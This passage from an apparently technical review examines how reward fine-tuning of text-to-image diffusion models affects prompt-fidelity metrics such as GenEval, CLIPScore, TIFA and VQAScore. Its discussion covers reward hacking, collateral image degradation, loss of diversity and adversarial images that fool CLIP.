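On a third benchmark, EvalAlign, the "faithfulness" score fell slightly for both models after tuning with HPS (from 0.764 to 0.757 and from 0.869 to 0.854). Hong and colleagues use this score to measure image quality, in particular whether the content is plausible, so the drop is only weak evidence that the images matched their prompts less well.

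### GenEval and CLIPScore after PickScore training

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) contains one of the most useful comparisons, because it reports two of the five alignment metrics for the same model before and after tuning. The study introduces a new training method and compares it with three published versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The developers had tuned each version with Flow-GRPO on a single reward, which we can identify from its highest score:

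| | GenEval | CLIPScore | Lettering (OCR) | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.63 | 0.285 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| Tuned on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.280 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.29 | 3.37 |
| Tuned on lettering | 0.66 | 0.290 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.95 | 3.15 |
| Tuned on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.293 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 1.06 | 3.18 |

The OCR score measures how well a text-recognition program reads the requested words in the image. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) defines a typical version as the share of requested characters that the program recognises.

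The model's GenEval score fell by 0.09 after tuning on PickScore, well beyond the usual variation of 0.01 to 0.02 between seeds. Its CLIPScore fell by only 0.005. Its ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores, which both take the prompt into account, rose considerably. A developer who checked only those two would have concluded that the model had improved.

The fall in the GenEval score could partly be detector error, since GenEval's detector handles some styles better than others. To estimate how large that error would have to be, suppose that 70% of the untuned model's images are faithful and that GenEval wrongly passes 19% of unfaithful images, the rate that roughly fits several generators in the GenEval 2 audit. A score of 0.63 then means that GenEval wrongly fails 18% of faithful images. For the score to fall to 0.54 with no change in fidelity, that rate would have to rise to 31%. The same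 calculation gives rates of only 13% for Qwen-Image and 20% for Gemini, two entirely different generators.

Some of the loss is therefore probably real. If the error rates instead stayed constant, the share of faithful images fell from 70% to about 56%, a larger loss than the 9 points on GenEval.

CLIPScore is harder to interpret because it changes so little. The same table gives a rough sense of its scale. Turning off classifier-free guidance, a standard setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt, lowers the untuned model's GenEval score by 0.39, to 0.24, and its CLIPScore by 0.048, to 0.237. In proportion, a fall of 0.09 in GenEval would correspond to a fall of about 0.011 in CLIPScore, but the actual change was only 0.005. CLIPScore drops clearly when the failure is severe, but a change of 0.005 is too small to distinguish a moderate loss of fidelity from a change in style.

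The two scores also come from different prompts. The GenEval score uses the benchmark's own prompts, while the CLIPScore uses those in DrawBench, which are more varied. PickScore training may have harmed counting and positioning more than other abilities, and it raised the lettering score from 0.59 to 0.68.

Gains like this are unsurprising, because a preference reward partly rewards fidelity to the prompt. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) finds that when people compared pairs of good images from strong models, they consistently chose the one that followed the prompt more closely. Tuning on such choices can improve fidelity to the parts of a prompt that influence people's votes while neglecting the parts that rarely do.

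### Training directly on pairs of images

Developers can also tune a model on people's choices without using a reward function to score new images during training. Diffusion-DPO, the best-known method of this type, trains on pairs of images and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Without such scores, the model has less opportunity to learn to produce images that a reward function overrates.

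In *Seeing Through Preferences*, Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026) used this approach on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. They started with 7,459 image pairs that people had judged, and made 100 distorted copies of each preferred image by adding noise, blurring, warping or removing parts. They then used two preference and aesthetic models to help select a varied set of these copies as the rejected images.

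After training, TIFA scores on 1,000 prompts from T2I-CompBench++ rose in several categories, even though most of the distortions affect quality more than content. Clearer images may contain more recognisable objects, which would be a real gain in fidelity. They may also just be easier for TIFA's VQA model to interpret.

The human evaluation cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the three raters ranked images by overall preference and did not separately rate how well they matched the prompt. They compared images from the original model and two tuned ones, and on one set of prompts they ranked Bansal and colleagues' version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 first in 78% of cases, against 8% for the original.

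### Stronger models have more to lose

The models in these studies were far from the best when the researchers tuned them. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, worked with FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, two strong recent models. They trained each on preference alone, using either PickScore or their own reward model, which had learned from about 5 million human votes on the Arena website. Two language models with vision then compared the tuned model's images with the original's. These are the shares of comparisons that the tuned model won:

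| | Gemini-3.5-flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, Arena reward | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev, PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram-4, Arena reward | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram-4, PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

FLUX.2-dev gained little or nothing, and Ideogram-4 got clearly worse. These figures make the tuning look better than it was, because each comes from the best of five checkpoints. On FLUX.2-dev, the reward kept rising after image quality had levelled off and begun to fall. Ban and colleagues observed that the tuned model added generic decoration and sometimes left out things specified in the prompt.

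The judges compared the images overall, so the win rates do not measure fidelity directly. A second experiment suggests that lost content was part of the problem. With Gemini as the judge, FLUX.2-dev's win rate rose when the training also rewarded the share of prompt requirements that a VQA model found in the image. It rose from 50.7% to 58.9% with the Arena reward and from 46.1% to 57.7% with PickScore.

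Tuning also damaged Ideogram-4's lettering so badly that Ban and colleagues added an OCR reward to all its runs, including those in the table. When a prompt specifies the text, misspellings make the image less faithful to the prompt. GenEval and T2I-CompBench would not detect such errors, because their prompts do not test lettering. TIFA and VQAScore could, but only if the prompt asks for text and the VQA model can read it.

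High scores on several metrics do not guarantee a better model either. *DiffusionNFT* used a combination of five rewards, including GenEval and CLIPScore, to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which then scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.293 on CLIPScore. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev with the same combination, the tuned model won only 29% of comparisons judged by Gemini.

### Training for lettering

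A lettering reward is narrower than a preference reward, but it measures part of prompt fidelity. If the prompt asks for a billboard with the words "gas next exit 2 miles", a model that spells them correctly follows the prompt better. But a model tuned on this reward may render the hills and the sky behind the billboard less faithfully.

In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned FLUX.1-dev on an OCR reward. With Flow-GRPO, the model learned to make the words very large and upright, which helped the text-recognition program. In one example, a map became a giant banner with no map features. Wang and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with their own method, GDRO, which learns from images generated in advance.

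They showed 21 people 20 sets of four images and asked which image in each set matched the prompt best. They also used UnifiedReward to grade the match from 1 to 5 on the test prompts:

| | OCR score | Human votes for best match | UnifiedReward alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.58 | 26.7% | 3.257 |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1% | 3.276 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.87 | 16.9% | 3.288 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.95 | 9.5% | 3.116 |
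| Tie between the tuned models | – | 13.8% | – |

At an OCR score of 0.87, the Flow-GRPO model got fewer votes than the untuned model but a higher alignment score. Its alignment score fell below the untuned model's only at the later checkpoint, which Wang and colleagues describe as severely hacked.

The votes are weaker evidence of a loss at 0.87 than they first appear. Of the 420 votes, 112 went to the untuned model, 71 to the earlier Flow-GRPO model, and 58 to the tie option, which covered only the three tuned models. If the voters who chose the tie preferred all three to the untuned model, 129 votes put the earlier Flow-GRPO model first or joint first. The remaining 179 votes went to the other two tuned models, and we do not know how those voters would have ranked the untuned model against the earlier Flow-GRPO model.

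The comparison between the two methods at the same OCR score is more convincing. People chose GDRO's image almost twice as often as the earlier Flow-GRPO image, while the two had almost equal UnifiedReward scores, with Flow-GRPO slightly ahead. Ties do not affect this gap. Even if the two Flow-GRPO models took votes from each other, their combined 111 votes are fewer than GDRO's 139. But there were only 20 sets, each contributing 5% of the votes, so a few unusual prompts could have produced much of the difference.

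People's votes and UnifiedReward's grades may also have measured different things. The voters chose a separate winner for text accuracy, so they may have ignored the lettering when they judged the match with the prompt, whereas UnifiedReward's single grade covered everything. Wang and colleagues attribute the grade's initial rise to more accurate text and its later fall to the loss of other details, which outweighed that gain.

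An invented example with TIFA's scoring method shows how this happens. Suppose a prompt leads to eight questions, two about the lettering and six about the scene:

| | Lettering correct | Scene correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 0.75 |
| Moderate tuning | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 | 0.88 |
| Heavy tuning | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 0.63 |

The rise from 0.75 to 0.88 is correct if all eight requirements matter equally. But the total does not reveal the first loss from the scene, and it falls below its starting point only after much more is lost. VQAScore could obscure the loss in the same way because it also combines everything into one number.

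The lettering results in *DiffusionNFT* only partly fit this pattern. CLIPScore rose from 0.285 to 0.290 and GenEval from 0.63 to 0.66. GenEval's prompts contain no lettering, so better spelling cannot explain its rise. Perhaps the tuned model drew objects larger or more plainly, which would make them easier to detect. GenEval could not have detected a missing map or a bare background, because its prompts do not specify scenery.

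People also saw little difference in the lettering. They rated the three tuned models as tied for most accurate text in 82.6% of votes, although the models' OCR scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. Some of the final gain in the reward probably came from making correct words easier for the OCR program to read. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, correctly spelled but slanted text got an OCR score of 0.50.

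### Which rewards and metrics have researchers tested together?

These studies cover only a few of the possible combinations. A dash means that they report no result:

| Training signal | CLIPScore | TIFA | VQAScore | GenEval | T2I-CompBench scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | – | – | – | – | – |
| HPS | – | – | no consistent upward trend | – | – |
| PickScore | fell by 0.005 | – | – | fell by 0.09 | – |
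| Preference pairs | – | rose | – | – | – |
| Lettering | rose by 0.005 | – | – | rose by 0.03 | – |

*CRAFT* (2026) probably belongs in the row for preference pairs too. It compares several preference-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL on prompts that include GenEval's. The last column is empty because Bansal and colleagues used prompts from T2I-CompBench++ but scored the images with TIFA.

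The most serious gap is that none of the results in the table comes with human ratings of prompt fidelity before and after tuning. Voters in the GDRO study did judge how well images matched the prompt, but Wang and colleagues compared the votes with UnifiedReward, which is not one of the five metrics. GenEval fell after PickScore training and VQAScore did not consistently rise under HPS, but without those ratings we cannot say with confidence that GenEval detected a real decline or that VQAScore missed one.

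## What do the scores miss when prompt fidelity is itself the training goal?

Developers who want a model to follow prompts better can use an alignment metric such as GenEval as the reward. This usually causes different damage than a preference reward does. The requested objects appear in the right number and place, but the background, realism or variety between pictures gets worse. This is collateral degradation, because the reward measures none of those things.

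### Two models with the same GenEval score

Several later studies repeat or build on an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's own checker as the reward. They used the benchmark's scripts to write new prompts in the same style and removed any that matched a test prompt, even if the two objects came in a different order. Most of the training prompts came from the categories in which the model was weakest:

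| Category | Share of training prompts | GenEval score before | GenEval score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 41% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 29% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Attribute binding | 18% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Colours | 6% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Two objects | 6% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Single object | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Overall | | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The benchmark marks each image right or wrong, but the training reward gave partial credit. For counting prompts it was

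$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\mathrm{gen}} - N_{\mathrm{ref}}|}{N_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the requested number of objects and $N_{\mathrm{gen}}$ the number the detector found. Five giraffes instead of four would earn 0.75 in training and 0 in the benchmark. For position and colour prompts, an image earned part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the position or colour was also right. Nothing in the reward depended on the background, the lighting or how real the objects looked.

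Liu and colleagues ran the training with and without a KL penalty. They measured GenEval on its own test prompts and everything else on DrawBench, a more varied set:

| | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Tuned with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
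| Tuned without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |

The two tuned models have the same GenEval score, but the one tuned without the penalty fell well below its starting point on every other score. The largest drop was in the score from DeQA, a multimodal model that estimates how much distortions, damaged textures and similar flaws harm an image. PickScore fell by 1.18, about as much as it rose when Liu and colleagues trained directly on it.

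The scores come from different prompts, so the table doesn't prove that the images that passed GenEval were poor, but other evidence suggests that many were. Liu and colleagues show degraded images from the run without a penalty, and Zhang and Liu's model, also tuned on GenEval without a penalty, produced every image with the same pale background. The fall in ImageReward and UnifiedReward may reflect some lost prompt fidelity on DrawBench as well as lower quality, because both scores also depend on how well an image matches its prompt.

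With the penalty, training took longer to reach 0.95, but the preference scores ended slightly higher than they started and DeQA hardly changed. Liu and colleagues describe this as very little reward hacking, which seems fair for that version. They acknowledge that reward hacking still happened on some prompts.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) repeated the run without a penalty and also measured CLIPScore. GenEval again reached 0.95. The preference reward HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73, while CLIPScore rose slightly, from 28.2 to 28.4 (cosine similarity × 100). A second alignment metric, not used in training, therefore also failed to detect the degradation.

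When He and colleagues trained a model with lettering rather than GenEval as the reward, also without a penalty, its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Liu and colleagues' lettering model, which was trained with a penalty, gained slightly on GenEval. GenEval can therefore detect some of the harm from training without a penalty, but not when it is the reward, because training then raises the score directly.

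### Does the improvement carry over to other prompts?

A natural worry is that the model learned only to pass GenEval. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran the tuned model on T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relations differ substantially from those in the training prompts:

| Category | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2D spatial | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| 3D spatial | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Numeracy | 0.593 | 0.675 |
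| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

This is good evidence that the training taught the model something general. The benchmark's judge models, such as UniDet and BLIP-VQA, were not part of the reward, so the model couldn't have raised these scores just by adapting to the errors of GenEval's detector. The 2D spatial score gained the most, nearly doubling, as we would expect given that position prompts made up the largest share of the training. The score for texture, which GenEval doesn't cover, fell by 0.010, but that may be chance.

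Two further tests gave consistent results. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on 60 types of object and tested it on 20 others, its GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. When they trained on prompts for two to four objects and tested on prompts for five or six, the success rate rose from 13% to 48%. In a similar test by He and colleagues, a model trained without a KL penalty on one to nine objects drew ten correctly in 28% of cases, up from 1% before training.

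None of this shows that image quality stayed high. Like GenEval, T2I-CompBench++ scores only what the prompt specifies. A red book and a yellow vase on a blank background can score as well as the same two objects in a furnished room.

The transfer test also seems to cover only the version with the KL penalty, which had kept its quality, so we don't know how the degraded version would have done. If it still drew the right objects in the right places, the scoring rules would not have penalised its lost backgrounds, and it could have scored just as well.

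### A rising alignment score and flatter pictures

In the GDRO study, Wang and colleagues followed this kind of damage over the course of training. They tuned FLUX.1-dev on the GenEval reward and again graded the images with UnifiedReward, for alignment, coherence and style:

| | GenEval | Alignment | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.618 | 3.297 | 3.619 | 3.238 |
| GDRO, step 700 | 0.852 | 3.428 | 3.575 | 3.165 |
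| Flow-GRPO, step 680 | 0.852 | 3.436 | 3.532 | 3.114 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 920 | 0.893 | 3.446 | 3.506 | 3.086 |

Alignment rises down the table while coherence and style fall. By step 920, a checkpoint Wang and colleagues call severely hacked, the images had become "almost flat drawings". A developer who watched only GenEval and the alignment grade would have chosen it as the best checkpoint.

In the same study's lettering runs, the alignment grade eventually fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts. Lettering prompts usually describe a whole scene, so losing scenery lowers the grade. A GenEval prompt such as "a photo of two trains" describes only the objects, so an image can lose the station, the track and the weather and still show everything the prompt mentions.

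This explains most of the pattern, but it doesn't account for the word "photo". Under GenEval++'s strict reading, a flat drawing of two trains isn't a photo, so these images became less faithful while the alignment grade rose. Many people would probably be more lenient, since users often type "a photo of" without caring much about the medium. Without human ratings of these images, we can't say how much of the change was lost fidelity and how much was lost quality.

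It is also hard to say how bad the damage was. Coherence fell by 0.11 and style by 0.15 on a five-point scale, which sounds mild beside the examples that Wang and colleagues show. Their user study covered only the lettering task. To combine the reward with the damage, they propose a corrected score:

$$r_{\mathrm{corrected}} = r\,(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2$$

Here $r$ is the GenEval score and $\hat{u}$ is the average of the coherence and style grades. For GenEval, $\hat{u}$ excludes alignment because alignment rose along with the hacking. The corrected score is 0.465 for the untuned model and 0.464 for the severely hacked checkpoint, so by this measure the loss of quality cancelled out the gain in GenEval.

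That result depends heavily on the number 3, which Wang and colleagues chose because $\hat{u}$ mostly lies between 3 and 4. If the formula subtracted 2 instead, the hacked checkpoint would score clearly higher than the untuned model, 1.36 to 1.08. The grades show that quality fell as alignment rose, but no formula of this kind can be used to determine how much loss of quality a one-point gain in GenEval would justify.

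### Malformed objects

Flat drawings lose detail, but an image can also keep its detail and contain badly formed objects. The 202 pairs of clean and defective images from Hong and colleagues test for this directly. A useful score for this purpose would be higher for the clean image:

| | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
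| ORM (yes/no question about the whole prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |

The detector and ORM gave the same score to both images in over 70% of pairs. For "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", each image got 0.4 from the detector and 1.0 from ORM. If both images contain shoes and a chair, they should tie on prompt fidelity. But for most of these pairs, training on either score gives a model no signal to avoid the defect.

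When the two scores did differ, the clean image usually scored higher. With the detector, this happened in 46 of 59 cases, probably because some objects were so malformed that it no longer recognised them. Severe deformities can therefore lower an alignment score, but slight ones, such as a slightly bent racket, generally will not.

The table doesn't include any of the five metrics, but its first two rows are similar to two of them. Grounding DINO does the same job as GenEval's detector, and ORM's formula is nearly the same as VQAScore's. VQAScore might produce fewer exact ties, because its probabilities vary more smoothly, but when two scores differ only slightly, the clean image wouldn't necessarily have the higher one.

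Although DeQA is a quality score, it scored the clean image higher in only 51% of pairs, no better than guessing. It measures blur, noise and damaged textures, and a sharp picture of a man with three arms has none of those. The DeQA score of 4.01 after Flow-GRPO training with a KL penalty is therefore good evidence that the images stayed clean and sharp, but little evidence about whether the objects were well formed.

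Hong and colleagues chose the pairs to contain visible defects, so we can't tell from the table how often tuned models produce them. They did see such defects with every training reward they tried, including the ones for prompt match.

### Equal scores, different human preferences

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer evidence in *The Image as Its Own Reward* on whether people notice what these scores leave out. They compared models that had nearly the same benchmark score but were trained on different rewards. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3 using Flow-GRPO, with either PickScore or an OCR score for lettering as the reward. They then tuned it again with their own method, Adv-GRPO, which uses reference images from a stronger model, Qwen-Image, to keep the pictures realistic.

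With PickScore, Adv-GRPO retrains the reward model whenever the tuned model's images start to score higher on average than the reference images, so that the references score higher again. An OCR program can't be retrained in this way, so for lettering Adv-GRPO adds a second reward term that measures how similar the image is to a reference.

Twelve evaluators compared pairs of images for 100 prompts per reward. These are the scores, along with the most striking human result for each reward:

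| Reward | Flow-GRPO score | Adv-GRPO score | Comparisons won by Adv-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.82 | 22.78 | 70.0% for image quality |
| OCR | 0.91 | 0.91 | 85.3% for aesthetics |

The lettering result is more relevant here because spelling the requested words correctly is part of prompt fidelity. Two models spelled them equally well according to the OCR program, but people strongly preferred the look of one model's images and judged that they matched their prompts better overall. The OCR score therefore missed the other model's loss of visual quality and some loss of fidelity to the rest of the prompt.

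Mao and colleagues did not run this comparison with GenEval as the reward, so it supports the point about alignment metrics only by analogy. The Flow-GRPO models also seem to have been trained without a KL penalty, since a separate run with the penalty reached an OCR score of only 0.80. The human preferences therefore probably show the harm at its worst, and a more carefully tuned model might have lost by much less.

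### Loss of variety

The five metrics score images individually, so they can't detect the loss of variety when a model draws nearly the same good, faithful image every time.

Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ReNFT*, measured variety by generating 12 images for each of 100 prompts and comparing every pair. They used DreamSim, a model that estimates how different two images look to people. If $d(x_i, x_j)$ is the distance between two images, the diversity for one prompt is the average over all 66 pairs:

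$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{1}{66} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the reward:

| | GenEval | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.654 | 0.339 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.802 | 0.176 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.946 | 0.149 |
| DiffusionNFT, then repaired with ReNFT | 0.937 | 0.231 |

DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score the most and cut diversity by more than half. On counting prompts, its images ended up with plain white backgrounds, which make the objects easier to separate and count.

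Some loss of diversity is harmless. Before tuning, the model failed about a third of GenEval's checks, and incorrect images, such as those with the wrong number of giraffes, add to measured diversity. Fixing these mistakes should lower the diversity score somewhat. But the last row shows that much of the loss was unnecessary. ReNFT uses the last 50 training steps to restore alternatives that the original model could still produce, and it recovered 43% of the lost diversity while lowering the GenEval score by only 0.009.

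The original model ran with classifier-free guidance and the DiffusionNFT and ReNFT versions ran without it, so comparisons with the original aren't fully controlled. Guidance usually reduces variety, however, so this difference should have favoured the tuned models. It doesn't affect the comparison between the two tuned versions.

In theory, rewarding correct content need not reduce variety. With a KL penalty and a reward of 1 for correct images and 0 for the rest, the ideal tuned model draws correct images more often but keeps them in their original proportions. If a fifth of the correct giraffe pictures were set at dusk before tuning, a fifth still would be afterwards. Without the penalty, a model that always draws the same correct picture also gets the maximum reward, so nothing in the training objective prevents the loss of variety.

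Training also tends to push the model in that direction. Bao and colleagues describe the process with a rough formula, in which $p_k(m)$ is the share of images of type $m$ after round $k$, $\bar{R}(m)$ is their average reward, and $\eta$ sets the speed:

$$p_{k+1}(m) \;\propto\; p_k(m)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, \bar{R}(m)\big)$$

Suppose 10% of a model's images have plain backgrounds and pass GenEval 95% of the time, while the other 90% show full scenes and pass 80% of the time. With $\eta = 1$, plain backgrounds make up 69% of the images after 20 rounds and 98% after 40. Full scenes almost disappear, even though most of them passed, because plain images passed slightly more often. Bao and colleagues offer the formula as an interpretation, since real training updates the network's weights rather than the share of each image type directly.

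The loss of diversity can also be hard to spot during training. Developers sometimes track a model's policy entropy, which measures how random its choices are. In Flow-GRPO, a fixed schedule sets the amount of noise in each denoising step, and training changes only where the step is centred. The entropy therefore stays constant, but *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found that diversity still collapses and the model produces similar pictures.

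Researchers who want to detect the collapse have to score sets of images. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which proposes another way to preserve variety, uses four such measures. One is the Vendi Score, which estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. Another, DreamSim, is also used in training, so the other three are more independent checks. The results from He and colleagues show why independence matters. Their method reached 0.95 on GenEval with a higher diversity score than the original model (24.95 against 21.84), but it also rewarded images for being different from one another, using a measure very similar to that diversity score.

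### Was the metric supposed to measure any of this?

A defender of these metrics could reply that nobody designed them to measure quality or variety. If both of Liu and colleagues' tuned models draw the requested objects correctly 95% of the time, then 0.95 is the right score for both, and GenEval is not at fault for missing the ugly backgrounds.

The reply is fair if the claim is only that the tuned model draws the requested things more often. The transfer tests support that claim, as does Bhatnagar's study, in which people judged the GenEval-tuned model correct more often than the original.

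It is also fair when the prompt specifies almost everything that matters. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han et al., 2026) builds a reward of this kind from scenes of coloured circles, squares and triangles. Each prompt specifies the background colour, forbids unrequested objects, and includes requirements such as "three red circles to the left of two blue squares". Short programs then check every requirement from the pixels. Little else could be wrong with an image that passes them all. A plain background can't count as damage because the prompt specifies one.

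Ordinary prompts don't specify most of the picture. Someone who asks for "a photo of four giraffes" expects ground under their feet, though the prompt doesn't mention it, and would be disappointed by four cut-outs on white. Li and colleagues also used their reward to improve results on natural prompts, and found that mixing it with other rewards, including PickScore, improved human preference. Checking coloured shapes could not have shown whether the tuned model had started to give its other pictures the same plain look.

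If a model trained for prompt fidelity can no longer draw backgrounds, it will leave them blank even when the prompt describes one. This is a loss of prompt fidelity, which the metric should measure, but GenEval would miss it because its prompts never ask for a setting.

The evidence on whether reward fine-tuning reduces prompt fidelity is mixed. On the more varied DrawBench prompts, the model tuned without a KL penalty lost about half of its ImageReward score, a metric that partly reflects how well an image matches its prompt. In He and colleagues' similar run, CLIPScore didn't fall, but it is too insensitive to rule out a moderate loss of fidelity. Neither study had people rate how well the images matched detailed prompts.

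The reply also doesn't help a developer who chooses between models using GenEval alone. Liu and colleagues' run without a penalty reached 0.95 sooner than their run with one, so the developer would probably have stopped there and released the model with the worse pictures.

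## Can a model raise its score without following prompts better?

A model can raise its score without following prompts better, because the judge model that scores the images can be wrong about them. The best-known demonstrations date from 2023 and used judge models that are now old. There is also good evidence that optimizing an alignment score can improve prompt fidelity, especially when the optimization is light.

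### Written words that satisfy the judge

In an early experiment, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used the vision-language model LLaVA to reward prompt fidelity. LLaVA briefly described each image, and a program measured how close the description was in meaning to the prompt. After training on this reward, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew animals riding bikes or washing dishes much more faithfully.

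When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the model learned to write text resembling that number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image showed eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA apparently treated the misspelt words as evidence that there were six turtles.

A typographic attack misleads a model with text placed in an image, and researchers have used patches of text to mislead CLIP. CLIPScore, TIFA, VQAScore and the BLIP-VQA part of T2I-CompBench could all be vulnerable, because their judge models may respond to words in an image. GenEval's detector is probably harder to mislead this way, since it has to find an object and draw its outline.

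The 2023 version of LLaVA doesn't show how current judges behave. A newer judge reads text better, so it might be more easily misled by a written "six", but it may also be better at telling a label from the actual animals. Ban and colleagues observed in 2026 that some reward models still encourage unrequested, garbled text. They added a penalty for it and used a recent model, Qwen3.6-27B, to check each image.

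Their observation doesn't show that the text misled a judge about the picture's content. An easy, direct test would be to take pictures with the wrong number of animals, write the requested number on half of them, and compare the scores.

### One image that matches many prompts

CLIP can also overrate images that contain no words. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for a single image $x$ that would match every caption in a set $C$. They did this by raising its lowest similarity to any of the captions:

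$$\max_x \; \min_{c \in C} \; \cos(\mathbf{t}_c, \mathbf{v}_x)$$

Here $\mathbf{t}_c$ is CLIP's vector for caption $c$ and $\mathbf{v}_x$ is its vector for the image. In one test, the captions were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings:

| Image | Cosine similarity to the captions |
|---|---|
| Each real painting, with its own caption | 0.27–0.33 |
| One image made by adjusting pixels freely | 0.54–0.55 |
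| One existing picture, with each pixel value changed by at most 15 out of 255 | 0.45–0.49 |
| One image found by searching the outputs of Stable Diffusion's decoder | 0.32–0.38 |

The freely adjusted image is unrecognisable to people, yet it scored higher than the *Mona Lisa* and the other nine paintings on their own captions. The high scores also extended to captions that weren't used in the search. An image made to match 25 categories of object scored higher, on average, than 87% of real photographs from 975 other categories.

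The last row is the most relevant to reward fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the image, and its decoder then turns the result into pixels. The search shows that this decoder can produce images to which CLIP gives too high a score. But Freiberger and colleagues did not tune a generator, so they did not show that training would lead a generator to produce such images. A KL penalty would also make that less likely.

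Freiberger and colleagues found the same weakness in two newer models, BLIP and SigLIP. They reduced the weakness in CLIP by moving its image and text vectors closer together. The freely adjusted image for 25 categories outscored 99.9% of real photographs in those categories before the change and only 3.2% after it. However, a new image made to exploit the modified model still outscored 63%.

A more recent experiment used CLIP as the only reward for an image generator. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, recorded how four scores changed during the training. They treat CLIP and ICT as measures of the match with the prompt, and HPS and HP as measures of human preference:

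| Training steps | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

At step 200, CLIP had risen by 3.4% while ICT had barely changed, so part of the early gain may not have come from better prompt following. Later ICT rose too, which suggests that the images did match their prompts better but became less attractive. That would be collateral degradation rather than reward hacking. Without human ratings of fidelity, we can't tell how much of the gain came from following prompts better.

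### Training prompts that copy the benchmark

A model can also score well on a benchmark because its training prompts closely resembled the test prompts. The clearest case is Liu and colleagues' GenEval run, which used training prompts generated by the benchmark's own scripts. Removing exact matches still left many very similar prompts. With 80 objects and four positions, the template for position prompts can produce about 25,000 prompts, and the benchmark uses only 100. A model tested on "a photo of a cat left of a bench" may have trained on the same sentence with "dog" in place of "cat".

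A high score on such a test shows that the model can handle new combinations of objects, but not that it would do as well with different wording, such as "on the bench's left sits a cat". Liu and colleagues' model also did much better on T2I-CompBench++, so it had learned more than GenEval's sentence patterns. But those prompts are still short and mostly about a few objects, so the improvement might be smaller on a long description of a scene.

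Sun and colleagues found that reward fine-tuning affected scores on short and long prompts differently. They trained FLUX.1-dev on a public set of prompts, using a mixture of CLIPScore and the preference reward HPS-v2.1, and tested it on UniGenBench++, where Gemini-2.5-Pro is the judge. With DanceGRPO, a training method similar to Flow-GRPO, the score fell from 61.1 to 60.6 on short prompts and from 69.2 to 65.7 on long ones. Sun and colleagues' own method gained 1.5 points on short prompts and lost 0.9 on long ones. They suggest that the training set contained too many short prompts.

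Researchers can detect overfitting to templates by rewording the prompts while keeping the same judge, and overfitting to a judge by changing the judge while keeping the same prompts. If they change both at once, as Liu and colleagues did in their T2I-CompBench++ test, success is good evidence against both problems, but a failure would not show which one was responsible.

### How small score differences become strong training signals

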